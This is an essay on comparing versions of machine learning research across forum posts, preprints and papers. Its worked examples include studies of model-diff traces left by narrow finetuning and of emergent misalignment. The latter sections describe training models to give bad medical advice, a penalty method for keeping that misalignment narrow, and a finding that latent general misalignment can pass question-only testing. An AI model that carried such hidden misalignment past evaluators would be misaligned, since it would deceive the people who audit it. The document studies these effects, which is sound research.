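Both earlier teams probably saw something real and overstated how much it explained. Chughtai and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they could "completely characterize" the circuits, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks. ICML accepted both papers with these claims, in consecutive years. Wu's team seems to have become more careful about its wording. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites the team's paper under the bolder title "Unifying and verifying mechanistic interpretations", and the later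 title begins with "Towards". Wu's team thanks its reviewers for improving the paper's clarity, but doesn't say who suggested changing the title.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later proved that, for any finite group, training almost always leads each neuron to settle on a single representation. The networks in the proof square each neuron's input and train on every possible pair, which simplifies the mathematics but makes them different from the networks in the dispute. The theorem supports Chughtai and colleagues' original observation about single neurons, but it doesn't show that the disputed networks multiply matrices.

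### What forum comments can add

Conference reviewers have to read the papers they are assigned. Forum commenters choose what to read and how closely, so some posts get careful scrutiny and others get none.

Commenters sometimes do work that reviewers rarely have time for, such as the blind trial of the love-minus-hate vector. Comments can also arrive before the paper exists, when the experiments are still easy to change and a critic can still become a co-author, as Manheim did.

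The main weakness of forum comments is that authors can ignore them. The activation addition team never ran the finetuning comparison that a commenter had raised, but a reviewer who made the same request could have marked the paper down. Reviewers are also more likely to know literature that the author and other forum readers don't.

In a discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, which tried to work out how alignment research should be reviewed, one commenter predicted that forum reviews wouldn't engage well with the details. The commenter thought existing comments rarely did, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Another user worried that public reviews would make some authors uncomfortable enough to stop writing.

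Readers can easily mistake an empty comment section for approval. Of the 184 biomedical preprints that Brierley and colleagues studied, only 28 had received comments on the preprint server. Forum posts may well attract more, but nobody seems to have measured how often commenters find real errors. Comments probably would not have resolved the dispute about shuffles, because someone had to retrain the networks and look at the neurons.

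### Where corrections end up

The easiest way to correct a research post is to add a note at the top. The author can do this within minutes, and everyone who opens the post will see it. Many corrections appear in less visible places.

| Where | Example | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| A later review on the forum | Sharkey's regret about the figure of 100,000 features | People who return to the post |
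| A new arXiv version | Ngo's change from "will likely" to "could" | People who open the latest version |
| A co-author's website | The admission that activation addition isn't the state of the art | Very few people |
| A follow-up paper | The coset account | People who check who has cited the original |
| Nowhere | The averages that were probably swapped in the grokking appendix | People who check the numbers themselves |

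Follow-up papers can contain the most thorough corrections, but the original doesn't link to them. The abstract of the 2023 paper by Chughtai and colleagues still describes an algorithm that networks "consistently learn" and doesn't mention the dispute.

Later citations don't always mention earlier disputes. In their survey of related work, He and colleagues cite Chughtai, Stander and Wu together as evidence that representation theory is a useful language for these networks, without mentioning that the teams disagreed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats coset circuits as an established result for shuffles and extends the idea to modular addition with "approximate cosets". Both uses of the earlier work are reasonable, but a reader who starts from either paper could miss the disagreement.

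Small errors are the least likely to be corrected, because people don't write follow-up papers about typos. Even the reports on the NeurIPS experiments contain a few. Cortes and Lawrence give 43 out of 166 as 25.0%, when it is 25.9%. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the correct percentage, but later give the number of papers in the 2014 experiment as 116 instead of 166.

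## How to compare the versions and choose which to rely on

Corrections often end up somewhere other than the version people cite, so a reader who wants to rely on a claim has to do some searching. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find every version of the work.
2. Date the versions, and establish whether the forum post came before the paper or announces it.
3. Write each version's main claim, scope, strength and evidence in one row of a table.
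4. Mark what is new, gone or moved, and look for a stated reason.
5. Search for corrections and follow-ups.
6. Choose the version that suits the purpose.

Anyone who only wants to mention a paper in passing can skip the table, but should still search for follow-ups.

### Finding and dating the versions

Authors often add a note to the top of a post when something has changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, an article on the interpretability company's website, has a note dated November 2025 saying that the method is now also called logit diff amplification. A reader who searched only for the old name would miss some of the later work. If a post has no such note, searching for the authors' names and the topic helps, because titles change too.

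On arXiv, each paper's abstract page lists all its versions with their dates. A link without a version number opens the newest one, so a reader who follows an old citation may see text that the citing author never saw. The title and the list of authors can also differ between versions, as arXiv explains in *Submission Version Availability*. If authors merge two short papers, arXiv has them put the merged text under one paper's number and withdraw the other with a note pointing to it. If they split a long paper, one of the shorter papers keeps the old number. The first and last versions under a number can therefore be rather different papers.

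OpenReview keeps a history as well. *How to check the difference between revisions*, a guide for the machine learning journal TMLR, describes a "Show Revisions" button below a submission's title. It opens a list of changes to the PDF and to the details entered on the form, and a "Compare Revisions" button compares two of them. When the changes appear depends on the venue. ICLR lets authors revise during the discussion, but the robotics conference CoRL allows only a one-page rebuttal and no update to the paper, according to its *New this year* (2026). Changes requested by CoRL's reviewers will first appear in the camera-ready version, which readers can get from the proceedings.

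Dates alone usually show whether a post came first. A post that appeared within a day or two of arXiv v1 is probably an announcement. One that is weeks older is probably a research post, even if it now opens with a link to the paper, since authors can add the link later. If the authors call the post an update on continuing work, or promise commenters further experiments, they hadn't yet finished the paper.

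### One row for each version

A project from the MATS programme is a good example for the table because all its stages are public. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied *model organisms*, which are models that researchers give a known quirk in order to study it. The team ran the same random web text through each model before and after finetuning, subtracted one set of activations from the other at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over 10,000 texts.

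The web text was unrelated to the finetuning, but the average difference still revealed what the model had learned. The team inserted this difference into a neutral prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. For a model finetuned on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Adding the difference to the model's activations, much as in activation addition, made the model write in the style of its training data.

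To measure how informative this was, the team gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been finetuned for. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had the broad idea and 4 meant it also had the important details. For comparison, a second agent could only chat with the models.

| Version | Main claim | Scope | Strength | Evidence |
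|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research post, 5 September 2025 | Narrow finetuning leaves readable traces | 33 models with four types of quirk; one model for the test of mixing in other data | Mixing "appears sufficient to remove the bias" | Broad idea: 97% of models, against 12% for the chat-only agent. Details: 60% against 6% |
| Preprint, October 2025 | The same | The same 33 models; three base models for the mixing test; little or no trace after ordinary chat training | Mixing is enough to "mostly remove this bias" | Broad idea: 91% against 39%. Details: 30% against 1% |
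| Abstract on ICLR's website | The same | The same four types of quirk | Mixing is "enough to remove this bias" | No figures |

The main claim is the same in every row, but the evidence changed a lot, which a reader who compared only the titles and first sentences would miss. In the post, the better-informed agent got the broad idea eight times as often as the chat-only agent, but in the preprint only a little over twice as often.

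The results may differ partly because the agent in the post used GPT-5 Chat, while the main agent in the preprint used GPT-5 with medium reasoning. The preprint moves the GPT-5 Chat results to an appendix and notes that the gap was even wider with a weaker agent. A stronger agent can learn more by chatting, which would explain the rise from 12% to 39%. But it should not be worse at finding the details, so the fall from 60% to 30% probably has another cause, perhaps in the instructions or the grading.

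The ratio for details went the other way, rising from 10 to 30 although the agent's success rate halved. The preprint's abstract describes the agent as "over 30 times better at identifying specific details". That ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the chat-only agent's 1% success rate. The 91% is 30 of the 33 models, but 1% of 33 is a third of a model, so the team may have calculated the 1% from repeated runs. If the chat-only agent had succeeded on just one model in 33, its rate would have been 3% and the ratio 10, the same as in the post. A reader who wants to cite the effect should give both percentages and leave out the ratio.

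The fourth step also reveals additions. The post suggested that overfitting explained the traces, meaning the models had adapted too closely to their narrow training data. For the preprint, Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the finetuned model's activations that carries the trace with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models tested then got worse at predicting the finetuning data. Two also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace is overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, did not, and the team thinks finetuning had changed its activations too much for the test to work properly.

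Some material appears only in the comments under the post. An author explains there that the team found the effect by accident during another analysis of activations on unrelated text, when they noticed that a single direction dominated the differences. The same author promised to add a commenter's suggested test to the paper's appendix. Readers who want to know how the idea arose, or who suggested which experiment, will need the comments as well as the post.

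### Searching for corrections and follow-ups

Most corrections come from people who cite the paper, so the first place to look is the list of papers that cite it. The list can be long, but titles with words like "revisiting", "robust" or "sanity check" often identify the papers that retest a claim. Reading later comments on the post and skimming the authors' later work can also help.

Researchers sometimes admit mistakes where few readers would look for them. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda uses the work on how networks combine shuffles to show that a successful prediction can mislead. He came up with the matrix-multiplying algorithm before the team had its key evidence, and felt very confident when the results fitted. Later work, he writes, found that a different explanation "was what was actually occurring". This concession is plainer than any in the 2023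 paper's abstract, but it may go too far, since the latest attempt to reconcile the two explanations found some truth in both.

When a follow-up disagrees with a paper, the reader needs to check which claim the follow-up tested. Teams often publish several papers on one subject within a year, and the criticism may concern a different paper or a sentence that the authors had already changed.

### Which version for which purpose

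No version is best for everything.

| Purpose | Where to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes and comparisons | The version with the latest experiments, usually the newest arXiv version or the camera-ready | Authors have had time to add baselines and repeat runs |
| Method details | The newest arXiv version with its appendices, and the code | It usually has the fullest description |
| The authors' confidence and motives | The research post and its comments | Authors write more freely there and answer questions |
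| Failed attempts | The research post, including its footnotes | Papers have little room for them |
| Relevance to safety | The post for the argument, the paper for the evidence | Authors often shorten or cut the argument for a conference |
| A formal citation | The version in the proceedings | Readers can find it, and it has been through review |
| The present standing of the claim | Recent follow-ups | No version can include what happened after it |

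The first row has an exception, because the most official version doesn't always include the latest experiments. The fairest comparison of activation addition with rival methods is in a text on a co-author's website, and that text is newer than the latest arXiv version.

Early versions sometimes include details about method choices that later ones leave out. For example, the team disclosed only in the first post on activation addition that it had picked its opening example from thirty attempts. Some experiments also appear in only one version. Anyone who wants to build on the attempt to erase gender information with sparse autoencoders needs arXiv v1, because v3 no longer includes the experiment.

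A research post is good evidence of what its authors believed when they published it, but it becomes a worse guide to their current views as they change their minds, as Nanda did about how widespread phase changes are.

The case for a result's relevance to safety is usually an argument about future models, which peer review does little to test. The grokking post and paper drew opposite lessons from nearly the same experiments. A writer who uses such an argument should attribute it to the authors as their opinion, whichever version it comes from.

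A formal citation should still point to the version the writer read. arXiv lets authors cite a particular version by adding "v" and the version number to the paper's identifier, which is worth doing whenever the wording or a figure has changed. If the idea first appeared in a post, it is fair to cite the post as well, to show who had the idea and when.

### Common mistakes

People sometimes cite a post for a claim that its authors left out of the paper. Minder and colleagues write near the end of their post that models are "always thinking about their recent finetuning". The preprint's conclusion doesn't repeat this, and it would be a poor summary of the preprint, because they found that broad finetuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot leaves minimal traces or none. The sentence can be cited for how they put it in September 2025, but not as the project's finding.

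A claim missing from a later version hasn't necessarily been retracted. Authors also cut true claims to save space or because they don't fit the story. Withdrawals on arXiv are easy to recognise. According to arXiv's *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal creates a new version with a public reason and no downloadable text, while the earlier versions stay readable. Authors may not withdraw a paper merely because they have updated or published it. If a claim disappears without a withdrawal, it is best to check whether the authors tested it again. The activation addition team did, and its "state of the art" claim failed. The sparse autoencoder team gave no reason for dropping its editing claim, so the claim's absence from v3 isn't evidence that it was false.

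Appendices get less scrutiny than many readers assume. ICLR's rules, including those for 2026, allow unlimited appendix pages but don't require reviewers to read them. NeurIPS likewise doesn't require reviewers for its 2026 datasets track to read supplementary material. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence for a result that appears only in an appendix. Such a result may still be excellent, and the grokking paper's appendices contain some of its most useful experiments. But a reader who relies on an appendix result should check its numbers and find out whether anyone has repeated it.

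Finally, it is risky to assume that the newest or most official wording has the most support, as the claims in the table above about mixing in other data show. For the post, the team tried mixing in unrelated text on a single model, finetuned on false documents about an abortion vote in Kansas. When there was as much unrelated text as finetuning data, the agents learned nothing about the purpose of the finetuning. The preprint covers three base models, and in one of them some of the telltale words never completely disappeared. In another, the traces vanished with only a tenth as much unrelated text as finetuning data, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

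"Mostly remove" therefore fits the evidence better than "remove", but the abstract on ICLR's website has the stronger wording. That abstract may well be older than the preprint's, as the ICLR abstract for the grokking paper probably was. OpenReview's revision history might show which came first. Even if the stronger wording is newer, it would need new evidence, and the abstract mentions none.

### Applying the procedure: general and narrow misalignment

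Another MATS project asked why emergent misalignment happens at all. A model that gives bad medical advice and is otherwise well behaved would fit bad medical training data perfectly well, so it is odd that finetuning produces a model that is bad in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated this by forcing a model to learn only the narrow habit and comparing the two outcomes. (This is Edward Turner, not Alexander Turner of the activation addition project.)

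The post came first, and its authors call it a research update on ongoing work. In the comments, they mention experiments still under way. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 with the two halves of the title swapped, as *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. In a later study, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than the task-specific kind, which is also the post's main claim.

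#### What the team did

Ordinary finetuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave a model that answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time and general questions in a misaligned way about 40% of the time. To get a narrow model, the team added a penalty:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{other}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets better at reproducing the bad medical advice. The second uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions on non-medical questions have moved from the original model's. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. With a large enough $\beta$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

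The team then compared narrow and general solutions in three ways. First, it measured the loss on the medical data while making the learned changes larger or smaller. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller changes, which the team calls being more efficient. Second, it disturbed the learned weights $x$ with noise $y$ at right angles to them:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,x + \epsilon y$$

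At $\epsilon = 0.6$, for instance, the result contains 0.8 of the original weights and 0.6 of the noise. The narrow solution's performance declined faster as the noise increased. Third, when the team continued training a narrow model without the penalty, it became generally misaligned.

| | In the post | What to compare in the ICLR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The general solution is "consistently more stable and more efficient" | Whether it is still the main claim, in the same terms |
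| Scope | Bad medical advice; one 48-layer model; three sizes of learned change, all at layer 24 | Other kinds of data and other models |
| Strength | The results give "some mechanistic explanation" | A stronger or weaker verb, and the evidence behind it |
| Evidence | General finetuning: about 60% bad medical advice, 40% general misalignment. With the penalty: up to 65% and 0% | New figures, repeated runs and baselines |
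| Open question | Why models have such a broad concept of misalignment | Whether the authors answer it, move it or leave it out |

The right-hand column lists what to read in the paper. Anyone citing the result formally should take the figures from the paper, since Minder's project shows how much headline numbers can change within weeks while the claim stays the same.

#### How strong the evidence is

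A commenter pointed out that the general models' lower loss isn't very surprising. The team trained the narrow models on the main task with an additional penalty, then compared them with the general models on the main task alone. An additional penalty usually makes a model somewhat worse at the main task.

The third test is more convincing because the penalty is gone by then. Both solutions are available to the model, and training moves it from the narrow one to the general one. According to the post's footnotes, adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually makes it narrowly misaligned. But that takes constant pressure from the penalty, while moving from narrow to general takes only more training on the same medical data.

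The authors also discussed in the comments why the general solution might fit the medical data better. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. Suppose a narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.99 on the 95% of medical questions it recognises and 0.01 on the rest. Its average probability is higher, at 0.94, but so is its average loss, at about 0.24.

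Another commenter doubted that a model would often fail to recognise a medical question. A third replied that it needn't fail outright. Someone who asks about jaw pain might need a doctor or a dentist, and a narrow model that is only 95% sure the question is medical has to hedge, while a general one can give bad advice either way. If so, narrow models should be less confident in their bad advice when a question is less clearly medical. Nobody in the discussion had tested that, and the author who proposed the original explanation cautioned, "I am not (yet) saying this is exactly what is happening". That reply is the best source for how sure the authors were in 2025.

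#### What the post is good for

Knowing about the failed attempts would save time for anyone trying to build a narrowly misaligned model. Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the obvious approach, still produced a generally misaligned model when only a sixth of the data was bad. The general misalignment disappeared completely only when the team diluted the bad advice to about one part in twelve, and then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Training repeatedly on about four examples could also produce a narrow model, but a weak one, and some models trained on very few examples gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

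The most important result for safety is in a footnote. With a smaller penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and seemed only narrowly misaligned. When the team scaled up what those models had learned, general misalignment appeared, which had been present all along but too weak to show in their behaviour. A developer who only asked questions would have passed such a model. The footnote gives no rate, so it supports the claim that this can happen but doesn't show how often.

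#### Where the claim stands now

In one of two 2026 follow-ups relevant to the project, Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how close it was to the finetuning data inside the model before finetuning. The finetuned models behaved worst on the closest prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When Li's team changed only the format of the data, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

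The paper disputes a result by Soligo's team, but not the one about narrow and general solutions. The disputed result, from a different 2025 paper, is that models finetuned on different harmful data end up with nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for data in the form of advice or ordinary chat, but found that the directions had almost nothing in common for a model trained on insecure code and one trained on medical advice. Using the code model's direction to remove misalignment from the medical model made it worse. Someone who read only that a later study had contradicted Soligo and colleagues could easily apply the criticism to the wrong paper.

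It still suggests a limit. The 2025 post used advice as training data and tested the models on chat questions. The general solution might be less favoured when the training data looks very different from the questions, as insecure code does. Li's main results don't test this.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with risky financial advice and then tried to cure it. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to be enough, and the model stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they used answers of similar length, they could misalign the cured model again.

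Their result is mainly a reason to be cautious about cures. It is less of a problem for Soligo's comparison, because GPT-4o wrote the non-medical examples used in the penalty to match the structure of the medical ones as closely as possible. But it shows that an accidental feature of the data can produce a convincing result about alignment, which is a reason to repeat the narrow and general comparison on other datasets.

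As of late 2026, the safest claim is that models finetuned on bad advice learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. Neither follow-up contradicts this. It is still unclear whether this holds equally for code, and why a model would treat bad medical advice and world domination as parts of one concept.

### What authors can do for readers

Authors could save readers most of this work in about an hour, most simply by saying what changed. In *To replace an article*, arXiv asks authors to give a reason for each new version in the "Comments" field, and warns that readers who don't find one "will generally assume the worst". The reason can be as short as "typos corrected, references added", one of arXiv's examples. A change to a main claim deserves a full sentence, such as "the method no longer outperforms all baselines when tested on the same model". Explaining the change matters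 most for late corrections, because arXiv leaves revisions after the fifth version out of its daily emails.

A longer list can go in an appendix. It should say which claims the authors added, dropped or reworded since the post, and why. When a paragraph is missing, readers can't tell whether the authors cut it for space or no longer believe it. The list should also explain changes in headline figures. The agent in Minder's project found the details half as often in the preprint as in the post, and readers can only guess why, though one sentence could have explained it.

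The post and the paper should link to each other. Minder and colleagues added a note to the top of their post recommending the paper, which is good practice, but unlike Goodfire, they didn't date the note. The paper should link to the post by the camera-ready version at the latest, and thank any commenters whose objections led to experiments.

Speculation left out of a paper should stay online in a post that labels it as speculation. If the old post has become misleading, a new one is better than a silent edit, because other people may have cited the old wording. The post should say how confident the authors are and what result would change their minds. For Soligo's project, the hypothesis about recognising medical questions would be a good candidate, because it comes with a prediction that someone could test in an afternoon, but readers currently have to look through the comments to find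 it.
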